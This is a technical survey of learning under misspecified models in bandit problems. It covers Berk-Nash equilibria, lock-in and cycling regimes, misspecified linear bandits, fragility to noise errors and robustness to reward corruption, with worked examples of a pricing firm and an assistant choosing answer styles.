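When a learner acts, its choices affect which hypothesis is closer to the truth. For the assistant that must choose between the "hurried" and "thorough" hypotheses, the answer depends on how often it uses each style. The "hurried" hypothesis correctly puts concise answers at 60% but wrongly puts detailed ones at 30%, while the "thorough" hypothesis correctly puts detailed answers at 70% but wrongly puts concise ones at 30%.

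Economists have a name for the points where such a learner can come to rest. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, defined one as a way of behaving, together with a belief, that meets two conditions:

- the behaviour is optimal given the belief;
- the belief puts all its weight on the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence, measured on the data that this behaviour produces.

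The assistant has two obvious equilibria. It can believe the "hurried" hypothesis and always write concise answers, or believe the "thorough" hypothesis and always write detailed ones. Detailed answers are best for users, but always writing concise ones is still an equilibrium, even though it loses 0.1 per round.

Esponda and Pouzo's main result is that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. They don't claim that it must converge. They also can't show that a learner that always optimises exactly can reach every equilibrium, so they show this for a learner that makes small mistakes that die out over time.

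They also point out that a false model can keep beliefs wrong even if the learner never stops experimenting. In one of their examples, an instructor praises or criticises students after each performance. Her comments have no effect, and each performance is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. But she believes that the next performance equals the last one plus the effect of her comment. If she praises every above-average performance and criticises every below-average one, the praised students do about 0.8 worse next time on average, and the criticised ones about 0.8 better. The hypothesis that best fits her data is that praise does harm and criticism helps, even though she has tried both thousands of times. This gives her a reason to start criticising slightly above-average performances.

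### Three regimes

An equilibrium is a point where a learner could stop, but posterior sampling may not reach one. Dai and colleagues give a complete answer to whether it does for two arms and two false models. Suppose model A recommends arm 1 and model B recommends arm 2.

Their analysis follows the log-odds, S, which is the logarithm of the weight on A divided by the weight on B. After each reward R, Bayes' rule gives

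S(new) = S(old) + log[f_A(R) / f_B(R)],

where f_A(R) and f_B(R) are the probabilities that the two models gave to that reward on the arm played. S rises without limit as the learner becomes certain of A, and falls without limit as it becomes certain of B.

The average size of this step on arm i is the drift, written here as D_i. It equals the KL divergence of B from the truth on that arm minus the divergence of A. A positive drift means that A predicts the arm better. Since posterior sampling draws A with a probability equal to its current weight w, the expected step is

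w·D₁ + (1−w)·D₂.

The long-run behaviour depends on the signs of the two drifts.

| Regime | D₁ | D₂ | Long-run belief | Average regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | + | − | certain of A or of B, by chance | 0 or Δ |
| Uniform dominance | same sign as D₂ | same sign as D₁ | certain of the better-fitting model | 0 or Δ, depending on which arm that model recommends |
| Self-defeating | − | + | never settles | Δ times the share of rounds on the worse arm |

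(If both models recommend the same arm, the learner plays it in every round, and its regret is 0 or Δ per round whatever it comes to believe.)

Dai and colleagues simulated the regimes with two models. Each model predicts an average reward of +1 on the arm it recommends and −1 on the other, and the noise has a variance of 1. D₁ is then twice the true mean of arm 1, and D₂ is minus twice the true mean of arm 2. So an arm confirms the model that recommends it whenever the arm's true mean is above zero.

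With true means of 0.6 and 0.2, both arms do this, and the learner locks in to one of them. With 0.7 and −0.7, the evidence on both arms supports A. With −0.2 and −0.6, both arms return less than expected, and each model becomes less probable whenever the learner relies on it. In 300 simulated 500-round runs of each case, beliefs behaved as the theory predicts. The models were identical in all three cases, so nobody could have identified the regime from them alone.

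In the self-defeating regime, beliefs never settle, but the long-run share of rounds on each arm can be calculated exactly. S neither climbs nor falls for good, so its upward and downward steps must cancel over many rounds. The share of rounds on arm 1 must therefore be D₂/(D₂ − D₁). With true means of −0.2 and −0.6, the drifts are D₁ = −0.4 and D₂ = 1.2, so the learner plays the better arm three quarters of the time and loses an average of 0.1 per round compared with always playing it.

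The assistant is in the self-confirming regime. Counting "hurried" as model A, the drift is about +0.19 for concise answers and −0.34 for detailed ones. These cancel out when the weight on "hurried" is about 64%. Above that tipping point, beliefs tend to move further towards "hurried", and below it they tend to move towards "thorough". The earlier run of five concise answers raised the weight to 72%, past the tipping point, but later chance results may still bring it back.

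The main theorem of Dai and colleagues correctly defines the chance of ending with A as a function of the starting odds. This function must equal its own expected value one round later, and it generally has no simple formula. An appendix gives one formula for both this chance of locking in and the tipping point, but they are different quantities.

### The better-fitting model can give worse advice

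Dai and colleagues' regret table for two arms lists zero average regret under uniform dominance. This is true only if the dominant model also recommends the better arm, which fitting the data better does not guarantee. Their formula for larger sets of models makes that condition explicit.

Suppose the assistant's designers had chosen a different pair of hypotheses. One puts the success rates at 65% for concise answers and 60% for detailed ones, and the other puts them at 20% and 30%. The true rates are still 60% and 70%. The first hypothesis is much closer on both styles, so the assistant becomes certain of it from any starting odds, writes concise answers and loses 0.1 per round. The second hypothesis has the right ranking and even the right gap, but its rates are so far from the true ones that its posterior probability falls to zero.

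A learner trained on a fixed dataset with any mix of the two styles would make the same mistake, so the feedback loop isn't the cause here.

### A firm with the wrong demand curve

Pricing has been the standard example in this literature since Nyarko showed in 1991 that a seller with a false model of demand could keep changing its price forever. Dai and colleagues adapt the example to posterior sampling. A firm sells a product that costs nothing to make. It believes that sales equal an intercept minus a slope times the price, plus noise with a variance of 1. It is certain of a slope that is wrong, and it considers only two possible intercepts.

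Let the intercepts be 12 and 8 and the believed slope 1. The price that maximises revenue is the intercept divided by twice the slope, which is 6 under the high-intercept model and 4 under the low-intercept model. True demand is 15 minus twice the price.

Charging the best price under either model produces evidence for the other model. The best price under the high-intercept model is 6. At that price, the high-intercept model predicts sales of 6 and the low-intercept model predicts 2. Actual sales average 3, which is closer to the low-intercept prediction. The best price under the low-intercept model is 4. At that price, the high-intercept model predicts sales of 8 and the low-intercept model predicts 4. Actual sales average 7, which is closer to the high-intercept prediction.

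With normal noise, the drift is the difference between the two predictions times the amount by which true sales exceed the predictions' midpoint. At a price of 6 the drift is 4 × (3 − 4) = −4, and at a price of 4 it is 4 × (7 − 6) = +4. These drifts are equal and opposite, so the firm charges each price half the time in the long run. Its revenue averages 18 at a price of 6 and 28 at a price of 4, so it loses an average of 5 per round compared with always charging 4.

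The table adds two variations with the same pair of intercepts. In each cell, the figure for the high-intercept model's price comes first.

| Believed slope | True demand | Prices | Drifts | True revenue | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 − 2 × price | 6 and 4 | −4 and +4 | 18 and 28 | moves between prices forever, losing 5 per round on average |
| 2 | 7.5 − price | 3 and 2 | +2 and −2 | 13.5 and 11 | locks in to one price, and loses 2.5 per round if that price is 2 |
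| 1 | 17 − 2 × price | 6 and 4 | +4 and +12 | 30 and 36 | settles on 6, losing 6 per round |

In the second row, the firm thinks customers are more sensitive to price than they are. If it starts with even odds, it settles on the worse price half the time, because the two drifts are mirror images and so is the noise. Each round moves the log-odds by an average of 2 toward the model that recommended the price, with a standard deviation of 4, so about three rounds in ten produce evidence against that model. A few such rounds at the start can permanently decide which price the firm charges.

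The third row shows uniform dominance by the wrong model. Because true demand is higher, the evidence favours the high intercept at both prices, and the firm becomes certain of it. But customers are twice as sensitive to price as the firm thinks, and a price of 4 would earn more.

Dai and colleagues derive a general rule from this. A firm that overestimates price sensitivity can lock in or have one model dominate, but it can't cycle. A firm that underestimates price sensitivity can cycle if the true intercept lies in a middle range.

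In the example with a believed slope of 1 and a true slope of 2, that range is from 14 to 16. Just below 14, the firm correctly settles on a price of 4. Between 16 and 20, it settles on 6, although 4 would earn more. Above 20, it still charges 6, but demand is now strong enough to make 6 the better price. An analyst who saw only that the price had stopped moving at 6 couldn't tell whether it was the right price.

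### Do more hypotheses help?

The cycling and the lock-in arise partly because the model allows only two intercepts. Dai and colleagues note that earlier economists studied a firm that made the same mistake about the slope, and found a single stable equilibrium when the firm considered a continuous range of intercepts and always maximised its expected revenue.

The first row of the table shows such an equilibrium. At any price, the intercept that fits the firm's sales is 15 minus the price, and the firm charges half of its estimated intercept. Both conditions hold only at a price of 5, with an estimated intercept of 10. True revenue at that price is 25, which is more than the cycling firm's average of 23 but about 3 less than the firm could earn at the best price, 3.75. A finer set of intercepts removes the fluctuations, but the slope is still false, so the firm continues to earn less than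 it could in every round.

For a finite set of M models, Dai and colleagues describe each round's evidence as a vector with one log-odds entry for each model relative to a reference model. Each recommended action has its own average vector, and the expected change in the learner's log-odds is the average of these vectors, weighted by its beliefs. They then ask whether any mixture of the vectors equals zero.

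If no mixture of models balances the evidence, the evidence keeps pushing beliefs in some direction, and the learner eventually gives almost no weight to at least one model. If a mixture with positive weight on every model balances it, that mixture is a balance point, but the learner may not stay near it. Dai and colleagues give two conditions under which the learner stays near, so that no model ever drops out. The first is that the expected movement points back towards the balance point from everywhere else. The second concerns the matrix that maps the distance between current and balancing beliefs to expected movement. If the symmetric part of this matrix has only negative eigenvalues and the noise is small enough, beliefs keep fluctuating among all the models. If those eigenvalues are all positive, with the same limit on noise, the balance point is unstable and models drop out. With two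 models, the matrix is the number D₁ − D₂, which is negative in the self-defeating regime and positive in the self-confirming one.

After the learner discards a model, the same tests apply to the remaining ones. A learner with ten models might discard eight and then switch between the last two forever.

Dai and colleagues expect permanent fluctuation among all the models to be rare in large sets. If the evidence vectors were drawn independently at random from a distribution symmetric around zero, the chance that a balance exists would be 2^(1−M), which is one in two for two models and one in 512 for ten. This assumption is strong because models that recommend the same action share a vector, so ten hypotheses about an assistant with two styles would have only two distinct vectors. Even when the other models are eliminated, the remaining model can still recommend the wrong action.

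The many-model results give only sufficient conditions. The first pricing example fails their strict limit on noise, yet the two-model theorem proves that this firm cycles. Dai and colleagues leave continuous sets of hypotheses to later work. Their theorems describe what happens as the number of rounds grows without bound, so they don't show how long lock-in takes.

### Which resting points survive

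Posterior sampling acts on random draws from the posterior, whereas most of the economic theory concerns agents who choose the best action given their whole posterior. For those agents, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack's *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (2021) sharpens Esponda and Pouzo's result. It proves that behaviour can converge to an action only if the action is a uniform Berk-Nash equilibrium, meaning that it is optimal under every belief over the closest hypotheses. The original definition of Berk-Nash equilibrium requires optimality under only one such belief.

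As with the fair coin, when two hypotheses fit the data from an action equally well, the learner's beliefs can shift between them forever. If a different action is best under one of them, the learner will eventually believe that hypothesis strongly enough to switch, so it can't settle on the first action permanently.

Their theorem holds however much the agent cares about the future. They also show that if an action is strictly best under all the closest hypotheses, an agent with suitable initial beliefs will converge to it with probability arbitrarily close to 1. But they don't describe long-run behaviour when actions don't converge. Dai and colleagues partly fill this gap for posterior sampling. They show that both lock-in outcomes in the self-confirming regime are strict Berk-Nash equilibria, and that which one occurs depends on chance and the starting odds.

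Dai and colleagues describe the self-defeating regime as outside the Berk-Nash framework. That is right about beliefs, which never settle, but less so about actions. Esponda and Pouzo allow mixed behaviour, and the cycling firm has a mixed equilibrium in which it gives each model a weight of one half, is indifferent between the two prices and charges each half the time. Under posterior sampling, the firm charges the two prices in the same proportions without holding a steady belief. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) takes a related approach to agents who optimise, using a differential equation to study how often the agent takes each action. These frequencies can settle even when the action keeps changing.

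*Which misspecifications persist?* (2023) examines when adding better hypotheses can free a learner that has locked in. A resting point persists if no new hypothesis explains the data generated there better than the current belief does. So if the learner is exactly right about the actions it takes, no new hypothesis can move it from that point, even if the learner is very wrong about the actions it avoids.

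This separates two cases that Dai and colleagues both call self-confirming. The assistant that holds the "hurried" hypothesis predicts a 60% success rate for concise answers and gets 60%, so its data will never favour another hypothesis. The firm that locks in to a price of 2 expects sales of 4 and gets an average of 5.5. It keeps its model only because the rival model's prediction of 8 is even further off. Comparing predictions with results would quickly reveal the firm's error but would find nothing wrong with the assistant. A hypothesis with the right slope would displace both of the firm's models.

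### Would more exploration help?

The usual remedy for a learner stuck on a poor arm is to make it explore more, for example by choosing an arm at random in a fraction of rounds and playing the arm that looks best in the rest. Whether more exploration helps depends on the regime.

In the self-confirming regime, random trials of the other arm produce evidence against the locked-in model, but there must be enough of them to outweigh the confirming evidence from all the other rounds. The assistant stuck on "hurried" would have to choose at random in about 72% of rounds. For the firm in the second row of the pricing table, even choosing every price at random isn't enough, because charging both prices equally often leaves the two models tied.

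The assistant loses less by experimenting at the start. If it uses both styles equally often for long enough, the evidence favours "thorough", and it can stop experimenting with little risk of moving back. This works only because the better style happens to be optimal under the hypothesis that best fits a balanced dataset.

Under uniform dominance, the same model fits the data better on both arms, so exploration can't change which model the learner settles on. It only makes the learner certain sooner. If that model recommends the worse arm, random trials recover a little reward by sometimes picking the better arm, but they don't correct the learner's choice of model.

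In the self-defeating regime, the learner already explores forever. As long as its beliefs keep fluctuating, the balance between their upward and downward steps fixes the share of rounds spent on each arm, whatever rule the learner uses to turn beliefs into actions. If the firm in the first pricing example sometimes chose its price at random, it would still charge each price half the time and lose 5 per round.

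Deliberate exploration can make things worse. In *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017) studied a seller who plans ahead and values information she can use later. (Their "misspecified prior" gives the truth zero probability, which this report calls a misspecified model.) The seller can charge a low, middle or high price. She has two hypotheses. One predicts a profit of 1 at the high price and −3 at the low price, and the other predicts the reverse. Both predict 0 at the middle price, so she learns nothing by charging it. The true profits are −1.3 at the low and high prices and −0.3 at the middle one.

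A profit of −1.3 is closer to −3 than to 1, so whichever outer price the seller charges, her beliefs shift towards the hypothesis that recommends the other. When she is unsure which hypothesis is right, she expects an average profit of −1 from an outer price and 0 from the middle one. An impatient seller therefore ends up at the middle price, stops learning and earns −0.3, the best profit available. A patient seller accepts the expected loss because she thinks she will soon find out which outer price earns 1. Neither does, so she never finds out and keeps charging prices that earn −1.3. A seller is patient enough to do this if her discount rate is below 6/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in profits.

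If her model were correct, the patient seller would be the one behaving sensibly. But she overestimates the value of information because she calculates it assuming that one of her hypotheses is true.

A related problem affects Bayesian adaptive experimental design, where the goal is purely to learn and a statistician chooses each new observation to be as informative as possible about unknown parameters. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) shows that if the model is false, the resulting sample can be unrepresentative enough to bias the estimates. For linear models, the bias gets worse as the model gets further from the truth. Observations that would be most informative under the model can also be poor at revealing that the model is wrong.

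In all the two-arm examples where the learner tries both arms often, its records show which arm is better. The cycling firm has charged each price thousands of times, and its average revenue is 28 at one price and 18 at the other. The firm can't use this comparison because it uses the data only to judge which of its two demand curves fits better. Exact Bayesian updating isn't necessarily the best method in such a situation, and *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) shows that some other ways of updating can outperform it.

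Keeping a separate average for every action, as the clerk does, would solve each of these small problems with modest exploration. It becomes impractical with thousands of actions, because the learner would have to try each one many times. Designers use models so that the learner can apply what it learns about one action to others, but at that scale they rarely have a model that is exactly true.

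## How much regret does an approximately correct model force on any learner?

Researchers have worked out how much regret an approximately correct model forces most precisely for linear models, where a small error can add several times its own size to the learner's regret in every round. In other important cases, the error adds almost no regret.

In a linear bandit, the setting of Zhu and colleagues' result on wide priors, an action's mean reward is a weighted sum of d known numbers, called its features, and the learner has to learn the weights. In a misspecified linear bandit, even the best weights only predict every action's mean reward to within ε. A news site might describe each article by 100 features, such as topic, length and age, and the best weights might predict every article's click rate to within one percentage point. Then d is 100 and ε is 0.01.

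### How an error of ε becomes ε√d

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, showed why such a learner can lose much more than ε per round. It predicts the rewards of untried actions by combining the results of actions it has tried, and the errors in those results can add up. Suppose the site has tried 100 articles, each with a value of 1 on a different feature and 0 on the rest, and each did 0.01 better than the best weights predict. All the fitted weights are then 0.01 too high. For an article with a value of 0.1 on all 100 features, the prediction is 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1 too high. This error is ε multiplied by ten, the square root of the number of features.

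Choosing trials carefully keeps the errors from growing much beyond this. A 1960 theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz implies that a learner can divide n trials among the actions so that its prediction of any action's reward is at worst as noisy as the average of n/d direct trials of that action. The same division limits the effect of model error to about √d times ε. If rewards are noiseless, trying about 630 well-chosen articles is enough to find one within 0.3 of the best, however many articles there are.

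For noisy rewards, Lattimore and colleagues use an algorithm called phased elimination. In each phase, the learner:

1. chooses a good division of trials among the remaining actions;
2. plays them in those proportions and fits the weights to the results;
3. drops every action whose predicted reward is below the highest prediction by more than a margin for noise;
4. starts again with a phase about twice as long.

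With K actions, its regret is at most of order

√(dT log(TK)) + εT√d log T.

The first term is the ordinary regret from learning. For 1,000 articles and a million rounds, it is about 45,000, or 0.045 per round, and the per-round figure shrinks as T grows. The second term comes from model error, and its per-round value doesn't shrink. For the news site, it is 0.1 per round, leaving out the logarithmic factor.

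The logarithm appears because the margin allows for noise but not for model error, so the learner may drop the best action. In each phase, it always keeps an action within about 4ε√d of the best one remaining, but it can lose that much again in the next phase, and the number of phases grows like log T. Over a million rounds, log T is about 14, which raises the second term to 1.4 per round. The bound is then useless, because the theorem already assumes that no action is more than 1 better than another. A learner that knows ε can widen its margin to allow for model error. It then almost never drops the best action, and the logarithm disappears from the second term.

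### When no learner can avoid the cost

Lattimore and colleagues also prove a lower bound, using a needle-in-a-haystack problem. When d is large, a huge number of actions can have feature vectors that are nearly at right angles to each other. One of these actions has a mean reward of δ and the others have 0. A linear model whose weights point towards the good action predicts δ for it and close to 0 for the rest, so the model is nearly right. But the learner can't work out where the good action is from the zeros it sees for other actions, so it has to try them one by one.

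The reward δ can be as large as ε√((d−1)/(8 log K)) without the model's error exceeding ε. Some problem of this kind therefore costs any learner at least

ε · min(T, (K−1)/2) · √((d−1)/(8 log K)).

This matches the upper bound, up to logarithms, when K is comparable to T. If T is much larger than K, the learner finds the good action and stops incurring regret. It could also ignore the features and run UCB1, which has regret of order √(TK). Leaving out constants and logarithms, this regret is less than εT√d once T exceeds K/(ε²d), which is 100,000 rounds for a site with 1,000 articles.

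For 100 features and 1,000 articles, the lower bound on regret is only about 0.013 per round, and it applies only to roughly the first 500 rounds. The theorems give the same growth rate for this regret as d increases, but their constants leave its amount uncertain by a factor of ten or more for a problem of this size.

A learner can get closer to the best action by running more trials, but it may need far too many. With 1,000 features, there are sets of actions for which finding one within 2ε of the best takes at least 18 trillion trials, even without noise. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (Dong and Yang, 2023) shows that if only s of the d features matter, a learner can get within a constant multiple of ε of the best action. The number of trials this takes is on the order of (1/ε)^s times the number of ways to choose s features from d, or about 50 million for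 the news site with s = 2. The paper also proves that a learner needs a number of trials that grows exponentially in s if its errors must be close to ε.

The factor of √d doesn't arise in ordinary supervised learning, where the measure of success is average error on the same kind of data the model was trained on. With enough data, average squared error falls to about ε². A bandit learner instead plays the action with the highest predicted reward, so it is especially likely to pick one whose reward it overestimates.

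### Where optimism fails

Standard algorithms can do much worse than the best possible learner. LinUCB, also called OFUL, is the usual optimistic algorithm for linear bandits. It adds a margin to each action's estimated reward to reflect its uncertainty about the fitted weights. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) showed that LinUCB can have linear regret when the linear model is misspecified, even with only two actions and one feature.

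For example, suppose the two-style assistant's only feature is brevity, which is 2 for concise answers and 1 for detailed ones, and its model makes the success rate proportional to brevity. The true success rates are 60% for concise answers and 70% for detailed ones. Whatever positive weight the assistant fits, it predicts that concise answers succeed twice as often as detailed ones. The margin is also proportional to brevity, so it is twice as large for concise answers. The assistant therefore never writes a detailed answer and loses 0.1 in every round.

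Ghosh and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with the best possible regret on truly linear problems, of order d√T, must have regret linear in T on some problem where a single action deviates from the linear model. In a linear problem with about √T actions, an algorithm with regret of order √T can try inferior actions only about √T times in total, so it relies on the model and tries at least one of them only a handful of times. If that action's reward is then raised until it is the best, the algorithm can detect the change only in those few trials. There is therefore a fair chance that it carries on as before and misses the best action in nearly every round.

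They propose testing the model first. The learner tries d + 1 actions several times each, fits the weights to d of them, and predicts the reward of the last one. If the prediction is accurate enough, the learner runs OFUL for the remaining rounds. Otherwise it discards the features and runs UCB1. The learner therefore benefits from the features when the model is exactly linear, and avoids linear regret when the model is wrong about most actions by a clear margin.

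The test can miss isolated exceptions. If one article in 1,000 breaks the pattern, a random sample of 101 articles has about a 10% chance of including it. If the sample misses it, the model passes the test, and the learner then runs the algorithm that can fail when such an exception exists. Ghosh and colleagues exclude such cases from their guarantee.

### When the ranking survives

A learner can avoid regret despite inaccurate predictions if the best action still has the highest predicted value. Suppose the assistant's one feature is thoroughness instead of brevity, with a value of 1 for concise answers and 2 for detailed ones. The model is still badly wrong because it predicts that detailed answers succeed twice as often as concise ones, which they don't. Its misspecification error is about 0.17, larger than the 0.1 gap between the two success rates. But with any positive weight, the model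 predicts a higher success rate for detailed answers, so the assistant always writes them and has no regret.

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, turned this observation into a general condition. Different mixtures of actions in the data produce different fitted weights. If the fitted model ranks the truly best action first under every possible mixture, the problem is in what they call the robust observation region. The learner's own choices then can't mislead it for long, because a skewed mixture can produce the wrong ranking only through noise.

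An exact test for this condition is to find, for every set of d actions with linearly independent features, the weights that fit their true mean rewards exactly. Any least-squares fit is a weighted average of these exact fits, so if each of them ranks the best action first, every least-squares fit does too. For problems inside the region, Banerjee and Gopalan prove that unmodified LinUCB has regret of order d√T. They also prove regret of order √T for a simple learner that plays the action with the highest predicted reward but chooses at random with probability 1/√t in round t. Neither bound depends on the size of the model error.

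These results don't contradict the lower bound of Lattimore and colleagues, which concerns the worst problem with a given ε. The theorem explains how a bad model can lead to good decisions, but a designer can't use the test to check a particular model before release, because it requires the true mean rewards. For 1,000 articles and 100 features, the test would also involve up to about 10^139 sets of actions. In the one-feature example, the assistant succeeds only because its designers picked a feature that already ranked the two styles correctly.

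### Errors smaller than the gap

A condition that is easier to check compares ε with the gap. If predictions can be wrong by about ε√d, a learner should still find the best action when its expected reward exceeds every other action's by more than that. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for contextual bandits, in which the available actions and their features can change each round. If ε is below about Δ/√d, where Δ is the smallest gap, the paper's algorithm has regret of order d²/Δ, up to logarithms, as it would with a correct model. The paper concludes that efficient learning is impossible in general above that threshold.

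For the news site, an ε of 0.01 requires a gap of about 0.1, so the best article's click rate would have to be about ten percentage points above the second-best article's. That is unlikely on a site with many similar articles. But confusing two nearly equal articles loses few clicks, so a requirement based on the smallest gap is stricter than necessary.

*Gap-adjusted* misspecification deals with this by letting the allowed error differ between actions. The model must be accurate for actions close to the best, but can be far off for bad ones. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) reports that earlier results for a uniform error all have linear regret, and shows that regret can be sublinear under the gap-adjusted condition. The condition suits a model refined mostly on good actions, but verifying it, again, requires knowing which actions are good.

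### Learning without knowing ε

Phased elimination can be run without knowing ε, but it requires the same actions to be available throughout. When the actions change, designers usually use LinUCB, and Lattimore and colleagues gave an example where it fails even without noise. The two features have true weights of 0.5 and −0.5. Each round in the first half of the run offers only one action, whose features alternate between (ε, 0) and (0, ε). The model error lowers the first action's reward by ε and raises the second's by ε, so their rewards are −0.5ε and 0.5ε. LinUCB therefore estimates the weights as −0.5 and 0.5, with both signs reversed.

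In the second half, the learner can choose between an action with features (2, 1), whose true reward is 0.5, and one that always gives 0. It predicts −0.5 for the first action, so it takes the second and loses 0.5 in every remaining round. This can happen however small ε is, as long as the first half is long enough for the learner to become confident.

A wider margin fixes LinUCB, but the designers have to know ε to set it. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar result with a more general algorithm for problems in which actions affect later situations. That result also multiplies the model error by √d, and the designers again have to know the error's size.

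Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, removed that requirement. Their method runs about log T copies of a learner, each tuned to a different guess at ε, with every guess smaller than the last by the same factor. A master algorithm treats the copies as the arms of another bandit and decides which one to follow in each round. The resulting regret is of order

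d√T log T + εT√d.

In such schemes, a copy learns only when the master follows it, so the right copy can look bad because the master has rarely followed it. To compensate, the master ordinarily needs to know how much regret the right copy should have. Foster and colleagues show that following a copy less often increases only the part of its regret that comes from noise, not the part that comes from model error. The master can therefore compensate by the right amount without knowing ε.

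Not knowing ε adds little regret. It multiplies the first term, which would otherwise be d√(T log T), by √(log T), or about 3.7 over a million rounds. The method also needs a regression procedure that predicts rewards nearly as well as the best model in its class on any sequence of data, but it allows ε to be an average error over the situations that arise, which may be much smaller than the worst-case error. The second term remains, so adapting to an unknown ε doesn't remove the regret caused by the model's error. The learner also doesn't find out how large that error is. Foster and colleagues note that ε doesn't appear to be estimable without knowing the true mean rewards.

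More recent work extends these guarantees to more general settings. *Bypassing the Simulator* (2023) allows an adversary to change the reward function over time. It does not require knowing ε, but this adds logarithmic factors to the guarantee. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) applies phased elimination to problems where each round's context depends on the previous one. Its misspecification term again includes a log T factor, which disappears if ε is known.

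### Right about the rewards, wrong about the noise

A model can also be wrong about the noise in the rewards. When the gaps between the arms' mean rewards are fixed, the best algorithms' regret grows only like log T, and Lai and Robbins (1985) derived the lowest possible rate. Posterior sampling and KL-UCB, a refinement of UCB1, achieve that rate in standard settings. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) showed that algorithms this efficient have almost no margin for error about the noise.

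Even with a correct model, such algorithms on rare occasions incur very large regret. The probability that regret exceeds x falls roughly like 1/x, so the chance of choosing a worse arm in a fixed fraction of all T rounds is about 1/T. The most likely cause is that the best arm does badly in its first few trials and the learner then seldom returns to it. The greedy learner in the two-style example fails in a similar way, but much more often.

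Underestimating the noise makes it more common. Suppose there are two arms with normally distributed rewards, the algorithm assumes a variance of σ², and the true variance is a larger number, σ₀². Expected regret then grows roughly like

T^(1 − σ²/σ₀²)

or faster. If the true variance is twice the assumed one, this is √T, or 1,000 over a million rounds, compared with about 14 for log T. The result holds for both KL-UCB and posterior sampling with Gaussian priors.

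Fan and Glynn emphasise that even the slightest underestimate of the variance is enough to destroy logarithmic regret. This result is asymptotic, and a slight underestimate may take a very long time to matter. If the true variance is 10% higher than assumed, the regret exponent is about 0.09, and T^0.09 is only 3.5 after a million rounds. Ignoring constants, it doesn't overtake log T until after about 10^17 rounds.

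Correlated rewards are probably a bigger concern for deployed systems. A thumbs-up rating can only be 0 or 1, so its success rate determines its variance, and the assistant can't misjudge the variance separately. But successive ratings can be correlated, for example when one user gives several in the same mood. Fan and Glynn analyse normally distributed rewards where each reward from an arm depends partly on the previous reward from that arm. With a correlation of 0.5 between successive rewards, regret over T rounds grows at least roughly like T^(2/3), which is 10,000 when T is a million, even if the algorithm assumes the right variance.

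The remedy is to explore more. Multiplying the amount of exploration by 1 + b makes the probability of regret above x fall like 1/x^(1+b), but increases typical regret by about the same factor. When rewards are normally distributed, assuming a variance at least as large as the true one has this effect. Unlike the ε√d term, the harm from a wrong noise model can be removed with modestly more exploration, because the learner's estimates of the mean rewards are accurate once it has tried each arm often enough.

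### Model error as a form of corruption

A learner with a linear model can't distinguish a world whose mean rewards deviate from the model by up to ε from one that fits the model exactly but in which an adversary changes each reward by up to ε. Misspecification is therefore a special case of corruption, in which the corruption level C, the total change over T rounds, is at most εT. For the news site, this bound is 10,000 over a million rounds.

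An algorithm that tolerates corruption therefore also tolerates model error. But when the error affects every round, C grows in proportion to T, so a regret bound proportional to C is linear in T. Such an algorithm also guards against more than it needs to, since an adversary can change the corruption from round to round, while a model's error for a given action in a given situation stays the same.

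Corrupted rewards can also be treated as model error, but the resulting bound is loose. Foster and colleagues point out that if an adversary alters the rewards in C of T rounds, the average error is at most √(C/T), which adds regret of order √(CT) for a fixed number of features. With 100 altered rounds in a million, that is of order 10,000. Algorithms designed for corruption typically add regret of order C, which here is 100. Foster and colleagues' result also covers only an adversary who fixes the changes in advance.

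The connection is more useful when the model's error shrinks near the best action. Liu (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, gives a general method for making any corruption-tolerant algorithm handle gap-dependent errors. A short calculation shows why this can work. Suppose the model's error for each action is at most ρ times that action's gap, and count only the errors in the actions that the learner plays. Since regret is the sum of those actions' gaps, the errors add up to at most ρ times the regret. If the algorithm's regret is at most A + kC, where A is its regret without corruption, then

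regret ≤ A + kρ · regret.

When kρ is 1/2, regret is at most 2A, so it is sublinear whenever A is. As the learner improves, it plays fewer of the actions that the model gets wrong, so the effective corruption falls with its regret. Liu notes that the general method doesn't achieve the best possible rate, but gives a specialised algorithm for linear bandits that does.

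## How can a learner cope when some of its rewards have been corrupted?

A learner can cope with corrupted rewards if it never draws a permanent conclusion from a short stretch of data. The best algorithms of this kind lose roughly as much reward as the adversary falsifies, plus what they would have lost without the corruption. This holds only if the adversary must choose its changes before it knows which action the learner will take.

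### What the adversary sees and changes

In the model that Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme introduced, there are K arms with fixed average rewards between 0 and 1. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner sets a probability for each arm.
2. The environment draws a true reward for every arm.
3. The adversary, who knows the learner's probabilities, its past choices and the true rewards, changes any rewards it likes.
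4. The learner draws an arm and sees that arm's reward, which may now be false.

The adversary can react to everything that has happened so far, but it can't predict the random draw in the last step. Since C counts the largest change to any arm in each round, it includes false rewards that the learner never sees. Suppose an assistant tosses a fair coin to choose between a detailed and a concise answer, and an adversary wants the learner to see ten false rewards for detailed answers. It has to falsify the reward for detailed answers in about twenty rounds, because about half of those rounds will produce concise answers.

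*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) studies a stronger adversary, who sees which arm the learner chose before changing its reward. In this model, C counts only the changes to rewards that the learner sees. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) calls this adversary more realistic, because a malicious user of a recommendation system sees the recommendation before responding to it. The ten people who agreed to withhold their thumbs-ups from detailed answers are adversaries of this kind. The three algorithms below assume the weaker adversary.

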